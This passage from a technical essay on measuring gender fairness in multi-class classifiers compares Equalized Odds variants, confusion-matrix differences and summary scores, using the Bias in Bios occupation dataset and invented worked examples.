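The strictest version, term-by-term equality of odds, is the full criterion. Putzel and Lee consider it important when some errors are much worse than others. Their example is a system that predicts whether someone will reoffend within one year, two years, three years or never. Predicting three years is a much worse error for someone who will reoffend within one year than for someone who will reoffend within two. If the system made the worse error more often for one group, equal overall accuracy across groups would not make up for it.

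The classwise version requires the classifier to be equally accurate for men and women in each occupation, and to wrongly assign each label to men and women at the same overall rate. It doesn't matter which occupations the mislabelled people come from. The classifier could call women surgeons "dentist" more often than men surgeons, and make up for it by calling women nurses "dentist" less often than men nurses. With 28 occupations, this version sets at most 56 equalities.

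The third is diagonal equality, which puts no conditions on the errors. Putzel and Lee suggest it for cases where every outcome is good, such as when a college is deciding which of its accepted applicants will also get a scholarship or a place on an honours programme.

Sabato and colleagues rejected diagonal equality because it implies that all wrong predictions have the same effect on people. They argue that it matters which wrong diagnosis a patient receives, and that a fair classifier should not make different types of mistakes for different groups. The same argument applies to occupations, at least when the label determines which vacancies someone sees.

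They also rejected a version that uses a single column of the matrix and requires women and men in each occupation to be equally likely to get one chosen label, such as "surgeon". They objected that this gives the chosen label a special status, whereas Equalized Odds (unlike equal opportunity) does not assume that one label is preferable to the others. A recruiter who only searches for surgeons might still reasonably choose this version, since the surgeon column determines who appears in the results, but this version would be a poor test of a classifier that serves searches for all 28 occupations.

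The recruiter's search also provides the best argument for diagonal equality. A surgeon with the wrong label doesn't appear in a search for surgeons, whether that label is "physician" or "poet". If being left out of searches for one's own occupation is the only harm that matters, the per-class accuracies measure it completely, and the off-diagonal cells aren't needed.

The weaker versions are also easier to estimate from small samples. The test set contains only about 34 women rappers. Even if the classifier mislabelled all of them, the 27 possible wrong labels would get fewer than two women each on average, too few to say much about any one of those cells. The single per-class accuracy for the same 34 women is imprecise but usable. Putzel and Lee found a related problem with their method for adjusting classifiers, which must estimate a separate probability for every combination of true label,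 predicted label and group. On small datasets, the method sometimes increased the disparities when they applied it to new people.

An intermediate option is to group the errors. Sabato and colleagues define fairness by the whole matrix, but their measure of unfairness can treat some labels as equivalent, such as two similar parties in a system that predicts votes. For occupations, the errors in each row could be sorted into "a related job" and "an unrelated job". Each row would then have two free numbers instead of 27, so the criterion would require 56 equalities instead of 756. The result could depend on which jobs someone decides are related, but diagonal equality also involves such a decision, since it treats all the errors in a row as equivalent.

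### The flaw in testing one occupation against all the others

Another common shortcut is to split the 28-way problem into 28 two-way problems, such as dentist or not and surgeon or not, and apply the two-class definition to each. The researcher then compares the true positive rates and false positive rates of women and men for each occupation. The true positive rates are the per-class accuracies. The false positive rates are harder to compare because the people who are not dentists, for example, can be a very different mix of people for each gender.

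Suppose the only non-dentists are surgeons and nurses, and the classifier labels 10% of surgeons and 1% of nurses as dentists, for men and women alike. Suppose also that surgeons make up 80% of the male non-dentists and 20% of the female ones.

| | Surgeons among non-dentists | Nurses among non-dentists | Non-dentists called dentists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 8.2% |
| Women | 20% | 80% | 2.8% |

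The male figure is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%, and the female figure is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. The test reports a false positive rate almost three times as high for men, although the classifier treats women and men in the same occupation identically. In general, the false positive rate for label $m$ is

$$\text{FPR}_g(m) = \sum_{l \neq m} P(Y = l \mid Y \neq m,\ G = g)\; C_g(l,m).$$

The second factor comes from the confusion matrix, but the first depends on the base rates, which Equalized Odds deliberately leaves out.

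The test can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real difference. If the classifier instead calls 37% of women surgeons dentists and everything else stays the same, the female rate becomes 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 1% = 8.2%, equal to the male rate. The test then finds no difference in false positives, even though a woman surgeon is 3.7 times as likely as a man surgeon to be labeled a dentist.

This also affects Putzel and Lee's classwise version. In their main text, they define the error rate for a label as its share of all the classifier's errors. In the appendix, they calculate it as the share of people outside an occupation who get its label, which is the false positive rate above. Both definitions pool people from different occupations, so both depend on base rates. A classifier can therefore satisfy the full criterion and fail the classwise one. The classwise version is a weaker requirement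 only if women and men have the same base rates, which they don't in Bias in Bios.

One remedy is to give every occupation equal weight. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain et al., 2025) does this in a study of models that recognise emotions in photographs of faces. It calculates false positive rates from confusion matrices whose rows each sum to 1, so the number of people in each row no longer matters. In the dentist example, the rate for both genders would be the average of 10% and 1%, or 5.5%. When the classifier calls 37% of women surgeons dentists, the women's rate rises to 19%, so the difference is visible. The average can still hide differences that cancel out. For instance, if the classifier called 5% of women surgeons and 6% of women nurses dentists, the women's rate would also be 5.5%.

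A drawback of equal weighting is that 5.5% is not the share of any real group of people. The classifier actually labels 8.2% of male non-dentists as dentists, which an advertiser might want to know. The unweighted rates are a reasonable way to measure how many women and men get a wrong label, but they can't show whether the classifier treats women and men in the same occupation differently.

Grazioso and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters in practice. They trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on two datasets with three classes each. One was US census data, divided into classes by income and education, and the other recorded whether students had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. They calculated an Equalized Odds score, defined as the largest difference between any two groups in any cell of the matrix. They then merged each pair of classes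 in turn in the model's predictions and recalculated the score.

| Data and groups compared | Full three-class score | Scores for each class against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Census, by sex | 0.334 | 0.091, 0.334, 0.178 |
| Students, by gender and international status | 0.614 | 0.431, 0.446, 0.398 |

For the census data, an auditor who tested only the low-income, low-education class would have reported a disparity of 9 points instead of 33. Some of this understatement is unavoidable because the full score is the worst case over all the classes, and each shortcut score covers only one. Reporting the largest of the three shortcut scores would have given the right answer for the census data, but for the students even the largest is well below the full score.

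None of these six scores is too high, so none is a false alarm like the one in the dentist example. The study's clearest overestimates were for a different measure, the difference in overall accuracy between groups. For instance, when the researchers trained a separate model to tell enrolled students from all the others, this difference was 0.404, compared with 0.243 for the three-class model.

The choice of test may also have legal consequences. Grazioso and colleagues point out that from December 2027 the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but that it doesn't specify which labels or measures they must use. They think a provider could formally meet this duty with a two-class assessment, even if the system chooses between many classes.

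### One name for several criteria

The literature uses the same names for different requirements and different names for the same one.

| Requirement | Names |
|---|---|
| Every cell matches | Multiclass equalized odds (Sabato and colleagues); term-by-term equality of odds (Putzel and Lee); Equal Odds (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Per-class accuracies match | Multiclass equality of opportunity (Putzel and Lee); Equal Opportunity (Zhang and colleagues); Diagonal Equality (Grazioso and colleagues) |
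| Per-class accuracies and pooled error rates match | Classwise equality of odds (Putzel and Lee); classwise multiclass equalized odds (Dominguez-Catena and colleagues) |

Grazioso and colleagues trace some of the inconsistencies. They found that a 2024 paper by Purificato and co-authors gives the formula for diagonal equality and states that it is also the multi-class extension of Equalized Odds. This is wrong by the definition of Hardt and colleagues, but it is an easy mistake to make. With two classes, Equalized Odds is equivalent to equal per-class accuracies, and extending that version of the definition to 28 classes gives diagonal equality.

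The name "equal opportunity" doesn't quite fit diagonal equality either. The original criterion covers only people with the advantaged outcome, but diagonal equality covers every class, so with two classes it becomes Equalized Odds rather than equal opportunity. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues state that their multi-class scores reduce to the classical ones when there are two classes and two groups. However, their equal opportunity score averages the TPR gaps of both classes, while the classical criterion uses only one. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that equal opportunity has no multi-class generalisation, and so prefer the name Diagonal Equality. This seems right, because it is hard to say which of the 28 occupations would be the advantaged one.

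Grazioso and colleagues show that one earlier paper uses "overall misclassification rate" to mean 1 minus the per-class accuracy. Requiring this rate to match is therefore diagonal equality again, although the name suggests a condition on the errors in the matrix.

Papers use the abbreviation "EO" for different criteria. Xian and colleagues use it for Equalized Odds, which covers the whole matrix. Proskurina and colleagues use it for Equality of Opportunity in "EO GAP", their summary of the TPR gaps in Bias in Bios. The safest way to tell what a paper has measured is to read its formula. If the true and predicted occupations in it are always the same, as in $P(\hat{Y} = l \mid Y = l,\ G = g)$, the paper has compared only the diagonals.

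## Subtracting the confusion matrices to find what class accuracies hide

Multi-class Equalized Odds holds when every cell of the women's confusion matrix equals the same cell of the men's. Subtracting one matrix from the other gives the difference matrix, which shows where a classifier falls short. Its diagonal holds the TPR gaps, and its other cells show how the wrong labels differ between women and men.

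### From predictions to a difference matrix

The calculation needs three facts about each person in the test set: their true occupation, their gender and the label the classifier gave them. The researcher runs the classifier on biographies that it did not train on, then counts, separately for women and men, how many people in each occupation got each label. Dividing every count by its row total gives the two gender-conditional confusion matrices. The last step is to subtract the men's from the women's:

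$$D(l,m) = C_{\text{women}}(l,m) - C_{\text{men}}(l,m).$$

Maity and colleagues call this quantity gender allocation harm (GAH). It applies to any classifier because it doesn't depend on how the classifier arrives at its labels.

In this invented example, a test set contains 300 women surgeons and 1,700 men surgeons, about the same proportion as in Bias in Bios.

| Surgeons | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Predicted dentist | Total |
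|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (count) | 210 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| Men (count) | 1,190 | 340 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Women (share) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Men (share) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

The TPR gap is zero, but the classifier mislabels female surgeons as dentists at twice the rate of male surgeons, and mislabels male surgeons as physicians at twice the rate of female surgeons.

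Multiplying a cell of the difference matrix by the number of women in its row converts the difference in rates to a count. Here, 0.10 × 300 = 30, so the classifier labels 30 more women "dentist" than it would at the men's rate, and 30 fewer "physician". Changing 30 of the women's labels from "dentist" to "physician" would make the two rows match. The fraction of women whose labels would have to change, here a tenth, is the row total variation.

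### Reading the signs

A positive number on the diagonal means the classifier correctly labels women in that occupation more often than men. A positive number anywhere else means it wrongly gives the column's label to women in the row's occupation more often than to men in that occupation.

Each row of both confusion matrices sums to 1, so each row of the difference matrix sums to 0. It follows that

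$$D(l,l) = -\sum_{m \neq l} D(l,m).$$

When a diagonal cell of the difference matrix is not zero, the rest of its row shows which wrong labels account for the gap. The bag-of-words classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised women surgeons 16.5 percentage points less often than men surgeons. The differences for the 27 wrong labels must therefore add up to +16.5 points, and the difference matrix would show whether most of that came from "physician" or was spread across many labels.

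When the diagonal cell is zero, the other differences in the row must cancel out, but each can be as large as the error rate. If a classifier gets 70% of each gender right, it could label the remaining 30% of women "dentists" and the remaining 30% of men "physicians", which gives differences of 30 points in each direction. In one illustration from Sabato and colleagues, a row of the matrix is 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 for one group and 0.30, 0 and 0.70 for the other, where 0.70 is the share of correct predictions. The errors differ by 25 points in each direction, close to the 30-point limit.

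Overall accuracy hides even more than per-class accuracy. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a hospital system that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and is right 85% of the time for every group. All the errors for one group are routine patients classified as urgent, while all the errors for another are emergency patients classified as routine, which could kill them. Per-class accuracies would expose this difference because the two groups' errors are in different rows. They would not expose the problem with the surgeons, where both genders' errors are in the same row and have the same total.

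The rows for physicians and dentists complete the invented example:

| True occupation | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Predicted dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Physician | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Dentist | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

Going by the diagonal, the classifier is equally accurate for women and men surgeons and slightly more accurate for women in the other two occupations. The physician row shows that it does better on women physicians because it misclassifies a smaller share of them as surgeons. Men physicians therefore turn up more often than women physicians when a recruiter searches for surgeons. If surgeons are paid better, some of those men may benefit from the error. So the +0.05 and the −0.07 largely reflect the same errors, and it isn't obvious which gender they favour.

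The columns, unlike the rows, don't have to sum to zero. Their sums (−0.09, −0.05 and +0.14 here) don't mean much, because they add shares of groups of different sizes. Some papers swap the rows and columns. Grazioso and colleagues put the predicted classes in the rows of their example tables, and in that layout the columns of the difference matrix sum to zero. Published charts often show only some of the occupations, in which case neither the rows nor the columns will sum to zero.

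The sign of an off-diagonal entry shows which group gets that wrong label more often, but not which group is worse off. In some applications, the labels have a natural order that shows which errors are worse. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a lender that sorts applicants into "prime", "subprime" and "reject". If it wrongly rejects 15% of the subprime applicants in one group and 45% in another, the second group is clearly getting the worse errors, since the lender could also have erred by moving people up to "prime". Occupations have no such order. "Physician" is nearly right for a surgeon, and a hospital looking for physicians may be glad to find one, whereas "dentist" is wrong. The women surgeons in the invented example therefore seem to be worse off, but this judgement depends on knowing something about medicine.

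Subtraction also discards the size of the original numbers. A difference of +0.10 could come from 0.20 and 0.10 or from 0.90 and 0.80. This is a particular problem with 28 occupations, because most of the error cells are tiny. If a classifier is right about 80% of the people in an occupation, each of the 27 wrong labels gets an average of 0.7% of them. A cell with 0.4% of the women and 0.1% of the men would show a difference of 0.003, even though the women are four times as likely to get that label.

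Dividing instead of subtracting would make such a cell stand out, but Sabato and colleagues, comparing possible measures of unfairness, point out that ratios have no upper limit and can become meaninglessly high. They also note that absolute differences are close to zero for any reasonable classifier when the label is rare. Publishing the two original matrices along with the difference is probably best, because readers can then calculate the ratios themselves.

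### What the difference matrix showed on real biographies

Maity and colleagues applied this to Bias in Bios in 2023. They were mainly interested in contrastive learning, a way of training a model to turn texts into vectors without labels. They started from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and trained it further on the biographies with a method called SimCSE. The method passes each text through the model twice, randomly switching off some of the model's internal values each time (dropout), to get two slightly different vectors for the same text. Training then moves these two vectors closer together and the vectors of different texts farther apart.

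At this stage the model has no information about which occupation goes with which biography. In a second step, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict occupations from the finished vectors. They split the biographies in the same proportions as the dataset's creators. To choose settings such as the number of passes over the data, they trained a logistic regression for each candidate and kept the settings with the best validation accuracy, so gender gaps did not affect the choice.

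They wanted to know how much inequality comes from the vectors, so they tried to stop the logistic regression from adding its own. They did this by weighting the training biographies so that women and men counted equally within each occupation:

$$w = \frac{N_y}{2\,N_y^g\,N},$$

where $N$ is the number of biographies, $N_y$ the number in occupation $y$ and $N_y^g$ the number of those that belong to gender $g$. With 15% women among the surgeons, each woman's biography counts about 5.7 times as much as each man's. The total weight of each occupation stays the same. (The researchers also tried two other weightings.) With these weights, gender alone no longer helps to predict the occupation, so the classifier has no reason to guess "physician" just because a biography says "she".

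In the invented example, the classifier was about equally accurate for women and men surgeons, but it tended to mistake the women for dentists and the men for physicians. Maity and colleagues conclude that comparing only class accuracies may be insufficient. They note that a common measure of Equalized Odds violations averages the absolute values on the diagonal of the difference matrix, and surgeons would add almost nothing to that average.

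The gender balance of the three occupations doesn't explain the classifier's errors on surgeons. In Bias in Bios, women are about half of the physicians but a minority of the dentists. If the classifier were simply assigning women to occupations with a higher share of women, it would misclassify the women surgeons as physicians.

As with the TPR gaps, the cause could be specialisation, for instance if a larger share of the women were oral surgeons. The study did not test this, but one could by comparing women and men within each surgical specialty. Grazioso and colleagues caution that adjusting for a variable in this way can hide a disparity if the variable is a stand-in for the protected characteristic, as a specialty might be if one gender had trouble getting into it.

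The classifier also called female DJs composers far more often than it did male DJs. DJs had a large gap on the diagonal too, as did rappers and models. In each of these three occupations, at least 85% of the biographies belong to one gender. All three are small, ranging from 0.4% of the data for rappers to 1.9% for models.

The researchers take these gaps as a sign that balancing the weights may not be enough to repair harm from the earlier stage, when the model learned its vectors from unbalanced data. That may be right, but a more basic limitation is that weighting adds no new examples of how women rappers describe themselves. The dataset has 136 of them, so a 65% training split contains only about 88, and weighting just increases the influence of those 88 biographies on the classifier. The gaps could therefore also arise in the second step, when the classifier is trained.

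Newer language models may well confuse different occupations than a 2018 model did, so the study is more useful as evidence that differences like the surgeons' occur in real data and that TPR gaps can miss them.

### An occupation in which both genders fare badly

The difference matrix can hide errors too, when they are about equally common for women and men. In the same study, the classifier correctly labelled 14% of female paralegals and 11% of male paralegals, the worst result for any occupation. It misclassified most of the rest as attorneys.

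| Paralegals | Predicted paralegal | Predicted attorney | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Men | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Difference | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.08 |

None of the differences is large, and the one on the diagonal slightly favours women. Someone who saw only the bottom row would probably move on to another occupation without knowing that the classifier had missed about six out of seven paralegals.

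The likely cause is the difference in size between the two occupations. Attorneys make up 8.3% of the biographies and paralegals about 0.4%, so there are roughly 20 attorneys for every paralegal. Suppose one attorney in ten has a biography that would suit a paralegal equally well. There would then be two such attorneys for every paralegal, and "attorney" would be the better guess for all three. The gender weights don't change this, because they leave the total weight of each occupation unchanged.

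Equalized Odds compares women and men within the same occupation, and by that standard there is little disparity among paralegals. But 85% of the paralegals in the data are women, so about 85% of the mislabeled paralegals are women too. A recruiter who searches for paralegals using these labels would miss nearly all of them, and if people lose work as a result, most of those people will be women.

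A pooled confusion matrix, which combines women and men, shows the problem at once. Maity and colleagues calculated one and found a similar result for interior designers, whom the classifier often mistook for architects. The difference between women and men was small there too. It makes sense to look at the pooled matrix first to see how well the classifier works for each occupation, and then at the difference matrix to see whether it works differently for women and men.

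The paralegal results also show how the difference matrix differs from the test in which De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gender words in each biography. In that test, misclassifying paralegals as attorneys was the most prominent confusion for men. In the difference matrix, the same error was slightly more common for women. The two studies used different classifiers, but they also measured different things. The swap changed only the gender words, whereas the difference matrix compares real women with real men, so it includes every source of unequal errors without separating them.

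### Distances between biographies

Maity and colleagues also looked for inequality in the vectors before any classifier uses them. Their measure of representation harm applies to the minority gender in each occupation.

The measure uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Let $\bar{d}(a,b)$ be the average cosine distance between the biographies in groups $a$ and $b$, let $g$ be the minority gender in occupation $l$, and let $g'$ be the other gender. The gender representation harm is

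$$\text{GRH}(l,m) = \frac{\bar{d}(l_g,\, m_g)}{\bar{d}(l_g,\, l_{g'})}.$$

A value below 1 for two occupations means that biographies of the minority gender in one job are closer to biographies of the same gender in the other job than to biographies of the other gender in their own. The researchers treat this as a warning sign of stereotyping. They found it for women architects compared with women interior designers (0.95), women chiropractors with women personal trainers (0.96) and male nurses with male dentists (0.97). Male models, women journalists and male teachers had values below 1 when compared with many other occupations.

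These values are poor predictors of the classifier's errors in the ten occupations reported. The figures come from the slides for *An Investigation of Representation & Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, the same study.

| Group | GRH with a related occupation | How women's errors differ from men's |
|---|---|---|
| Women surgeons | 0.95 (dentist) | More often called dentists |
| Women attorneys | 0.94 (paralegal) | No corresponding difference |
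| Women DJs | 1.09 (composer) | Much more often called composers |

Only the results for surgeons match expectations. Women attorneys have the lowest value of the three, but the classifier's errors don't reflect this. Women DJs are further from women composers than from male DJs, but the classifier still misclassifies them as composers.

Maity and colleagues suggest that the logistic regression uses only the features most relevant to the task, while the distance uses all of them. A made-up case with two features shows how this could work. The first number in each vector describes a person's legal work and the second their writing style. Women attorneys are at (1, 1), men attorneys at (1, −1) and women paralegals at (−0.5, 1). The cosine distance from the women attorneys is 0.68 to the women paralegals and 1 to the men attorneys, so the GRH is 0.68, far lower than any value in the study. But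 a classifier that uses only the first number treats women and men attorneys identically, and can separate both from the paralegals perfectly.

The attorneys' case has a simpler explanation. The classifier rarely predicts "paralegal" even for actual paralegals, so it is unlikely to give that label to many attorneys of either gender. Even if the women's biographies closely resemble those of paralegals, the much larger number of attorneys in the training data pushes the classifier toward predicting "attorney".

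Each cell of the difference matrix also compares women's errors with men's, whereas GRH uses only the minority gender's distances. If men attorneys were as close to men paralegals as women attorneys are to women paralegals, the classifier might mistake attorneys of both genders for paralegals equally often, in which case the difference would be zero.

Finally, GRH depends on how much the biographies in the other occupation resemble one another. If all the vectors have length 1, the average distance between two groups is

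$$\bar{d}(a,b) = 1 - \mu_a \cdot \mu_b,$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the groups' average vectors. Vectors that point in similar directions have a longer average than vectors that are spread out, so a tightly packed group can come out as close to many others. Dentists may be such a group. In the slides, women composers are closer to women dentists (1.06) than to women rappers (1.10), which is hard to explain by any similarity between the jobs. Women surgeons are even marginally closer to women dentists (0.95) than to other women surgeons (0.96). That last difference is too small to rely on, especially as the researchers trained only one set of vectors on the biographies and so couldn't see how much the values vary from one training run to another.

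### The causal analysis used images

The paper argues that representation harm contributes to allocation harm. Its evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten equally large classes, such as automobiles, trucks and deer. The researchers removed 99% of the training images in one class and measured how often a classifier then mistook that class for another. They too subtracted one confusion matrix from another, but the matrices came from two classifiers instead of two genders.

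The researchers could remove images when the model learned its vectors, when the final classifier learned to label those vectors, or at both stages. Removing automobiles at both stages raised the share of automobiles labeled as trucks by 79.8 percentage points. Removing them only at the first stage raised it by 6.2 points. The researchers attribute this 6.2-point increase to representation harm, because only the vectors had changed. For the six classes in their main results, removing images only at the first stage reduced accuracy by 7.9 to 15.5 points.

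Poor vectors did cause errors, but for automobiles they accounted for only about 8% of the increase in this mistake. The experiment also did not involve gender, since the researchers made a whole class of images rare, not a minority within a class.

They did not repeat the analysis on Bias in Bios because it requires a comparison model trained on balanced data, and they considered it infeasible to balance the dataset. A smaller balanced version might be possible, like the sample of 21 occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues used to test for leftover gender information. But an experiment on that sample would leave out rappers, DJs and models, the three occupations that Maity and colleagues single out for their large accuracy gaps, because each has too few biographies of one gender.

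## Summarising the difference matrix in one number

With 28 occupations, a difference matrix has 784 cells, too many for most decisions that depend on it. An employer choosing between two classifiers wants to know which one treats women and men more equally, and a regulator who sets a limit needs a single number to compare against that limit. Grazioso and colleagues note that practitioners commonly pick a threshold and accept any model that scores below it. But there is no agreed way to calculate the score. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) observe in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* that some papers use the largest difference between groups and others use an average.

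Every summary discards something. To see what, suppose that a classifier chooses between three occupations for these 10,000 invented people:

| True occupation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 300 | 1,700 |
| Physician | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Dentist | 900 | 1,700 |

The classifier labels 96% of physicians and 96% of dentists correctly and gives each of the two wrong labels to 2%, with no difference between women and men. As in the earlier example, the shares of surgeons labelled surgeon, physician and dentist are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 for women, and 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for men. The difference matrix is therefore zero everywhere except in the surgeon row, which is 0, −0.10, +0.10.

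### The diagonal and the largest cell

The mean absolute diagonal averages the sizes of the TPR gaps over the $K$ occupations:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l} |D(l,l)|.$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use it as their equal opportunity score. The root-mean-square TPR gap is similar but gives large gaps more weight. Both are zero for the invented classifier because neither uses the off-diagonal cells.

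Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also report overall disparity, an older measure based on the ratio of TPRs instead of their difference. For two groups, it divides the lower TPR in each class by the higher one, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over the classes. A given gap therefore counts for more when both TPRs are low. This is useful if the concern is how much a search reduces a minority's share, but it too covers only the diagonal.

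Grazioso and colleagues use the largest cell instead:

$$\max_{l,m} |D(l,m)|.$$

This measure also runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.10 in the example. Its stated justification is the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a system should be judged by how it treats the most disadvantaged group. The principle supports the measure only loosely, because the largest difference may be one that benefits the disadvantaged group, and taking the absolute value removes the sign that would show this.

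Using the largest cell as the score also leaves out the other 783. Suppose that women surgeons get 13 of the wrong labels one percentage point more often than men, and another 13 one point less often. The largest cell is then 0.01, even though the classifier distributes 13% of the labels differently. The score also depends on how finely the list divides the occupations. Merging two similar labels can raise it, because two differences of +0.05 become one of +0.10.

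### Row total variation

Row total variation uses every cell in a row:

$$\text{TV}(l) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m} |D(l,m)|.$$

The measure includes a half because each row of the difference matrix sums to zero, so every surplus of one label has a matching shortage of others. For the surgeons, the measure is half of 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.10. It is 0 if women and men in the occupation get all the labels at the same rates, and 1 if they never get the same label.

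Row total variation is the share of women in an occupation whose labels would have to change to match the men's. It also has a meaning for recruiters, who might search for everyone with any of several labels, such as "surgeon" or "physician". It is the largest possible difference between the share of the occupation's women and the share of its men that such a search returns. A search can also use a single label, so row total variation is never smaller than the TPR gap or any other cell in its row.

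The simplest way to combine the rows is to average them, which gives 0.10/3 = 0.033 in the example. The alternative is to weight each row by the number of people in the occupation:

$$\sum_{l} P(Y=l)\,\text{TV}(l).$$

Surgeons are 20% of the 10,000 people, so weighting by size gives 0.020. The choice of average matters more in Bias in Bios, which has 84 times as many professors as rappers. If the row total variation for rappers were 0.5, that row would add 0.018 to the equal average but only 0.0018 to the weighted one. Weighting by size suits someone who wants to know how many people a disparity affects. The equal average keeps disparities in small occupations visible, but the rows for those occupations are also the noisiest, and chance differences increase absolute values.

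Either average can hide one very bad row. Dentcheva and Tian train classifiers on objectives that fall between an average and a maximum. One objective adds a penalty for groups whose risk of misclassification is above average, and another mixes the overall average with the average for the worst-off groups. An auditor could similarly report the mean row total variation for, say, the three worst occupations.

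### The term-by-term score

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, in their 2025 study of facial expressions, also average the absolute differences over the whole matrix:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{m} |D(l,m)|.$$

The scale of this score depends on the number of classes. With two groups, the absolute values in a row of $K$ cells add up to at most 2, so their average can't exceed $2/K$. That limit is 1 for two classes, 0.29 for the seven expressions in the study and 0.071 for 28 occupations. On Bias in Bios, a seemingly negligible score of 0.02 would mean an average row total variation of 0.28.

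Multiplying the score by $K/2$ turns it into the average row total variation and removes the problem, but only for two groups. With more groups, the study takes the largest difference between any two groups in each cell, which raises the score's upper limit. For five racial groups and seven expressions, the limit is 5/7, or about 0.71, so the study's gender and race scores are not on the same scale.

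### Mean Equalized Odds

Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, measure the fairness of their classifiers with mean Equalized Odds (MEO):

$$\text{MEO} = \max_{m}\; \frac{|\text{TPR gap}(m)| + |\text{FPR gap}(m)|}{2}.$$

The FPR gap is the difference between women's and men's false positive rates for a label. MEO averages the TPR and FPR gaps for each occupation and keeps the largest result, so despite its name it is not an average over occupations. It runs from 0 to 1, and with two classes it is zero exactly when Equalized Odds holds.

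With more classes, base rates also affect the score, as they do in any test of one occupation against all the others. In the example, all the TPR gaps are zero, and the false positive rates are as follows.

| Label | Women outside the occupation who get it | Men outside the occupation who get it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Physician | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Dentist | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The largest gap is 7 points, for "physician", so MEO is 0.035. But much of that gap exists because surgeons make up half of the men who aren't physicians and only a quarter of the women who aren't. If the classifier treated women surgeons as it treats men surgeons, MEO would still be 0.023. The gap for "dentist" is even in the wrong direction. Men get this label by mistake more often overall, although the classifier treats men and women differently only if they are surgeons, and it mislabels women surgeons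 as dentists twice as often as men surgeons.

### The share of people whom the classifier treats differently

Sabato and colleagues wanted a score with a plain meaning, like an error rate. They suppose that the classifier has a baseline way of labelling people in an occupation but departs from it for some of them. Their score is the smallest share of people for whom the classifier must depart from it.

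Let $w$ and $v$ be the women's and men's rows for one occupation, and let $b$ be the baseline row. Each gender's row is then a mixture. For women,

$$w = (1-\eta_w)\,b + \eta_w\,n_w,$$

where $\eta_w$ is the share of women whom the classifier treats differently and $n_w$ is the row of labels that those women get. Men have an equivalent mixture with $\eta_m$ and $n_m$. Nobody observes the baseline, so the measure uses the one that makes the total as small as possible. If women are a share $\pi$ of the occupation, the score for the row is

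$$\min_{b}\; \left[\pi\,\eta_w + (1-\pi)\,\eta_m\right].$$

For any given baseline, $\eta_w$ is easy to find. The women who get baseline treatment can't receive a label more often than women as a whole do, so $(1-\eta_w)\,b(m) \le w(m)$ for every label $m$. The smallest value that satisfies this is

$$\eta_w = 1 - \min_{m} \frac{w(m)}{b(m)}.$$

For the surgeons, three baselines are worth comparing: the men's row, the women's row, and the overlap between them. The overlap is the smaller number in each column (0.70, 0.10, 0.10), rescaled so that the three sum to 1.

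| Baseline | Women treated differently | Men treated differently | Total if women are 50% of surgeons | Total if women are 14.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's row | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| Women's row | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.427 |
| Overlap | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No other baseline does better. If women are half of the surgeons, the score is 0.10, from the overlap. If they are 14.6%, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set, the score is 0.146 × 0.5 = 0.073, from the men's row. The mean absolute diagonal is 0 in both cases. The score for the whole classifier is the sum of the row scores, each weighted by the occupation's share of the population.

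The first line gives 50%, even though changing the labels of 10% of the women would make the rows match. The baseline labels 20% of surgeons as physicians. In the example, 30 of the 300 women get that label, which is 20% of 150, so the label is common enough for a group of 150 women treated like the men. The other 150 belong to a group that the classifier never labels as physicians.

The score has the advantage of using the same unit as the error rate, a share of people, so the two can be combined. Sabato and colleagues do this with a weight $\beta$:

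$$\beta \times \text{unfairness} + (1-\beta) \times \text{error}.$$

They can also put a lower limit on this sum without any confusion matrix, using only how common each true and predicted label is in each group. In one example, the true label is positive for 30% of people in one region and 70% in another, equally large region, and a classifier predicts positive labels for 50% and 70%. The classifier could be wrong about as few as 10% of people, but only by being unfair. A fair classifier with the same prediction rates would be wrong about 25%.

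The same unit is also a weakness when the affected group is small. Taking the majority's row as the baseline gives a score no higher than the minority's share, so the measure can't exceed 0.5 for two genders. Women are about a tenth of the rappers in Bias in Bios. Even if the classifier treated all of them differently from the men, they would add only about 0.0003 to the overall score.

The measure can give a low score to a large relative disparity in a rare label, although Sabato and colleagues argue that it works well for rare labels. They write that unfairness will be high if one group gets wrong diagnoses of a rare disease twice as often as another. But suppose two groups are equally large and the classifier wrongly diagnoses 0.1% of the healthy people in one and 0.2% in the other. With the first group's row as the baseline, the classifier treats only about 0.1% of the second group differently,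 and their formula gives a score of about 0.0005. If the disparity is in missed diagnoses instead, the score can't exceed the share of people who have the disease.

Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate the exact minimum for more than two labels, so their software gives a lower and an upper bound.

### How the scores compare

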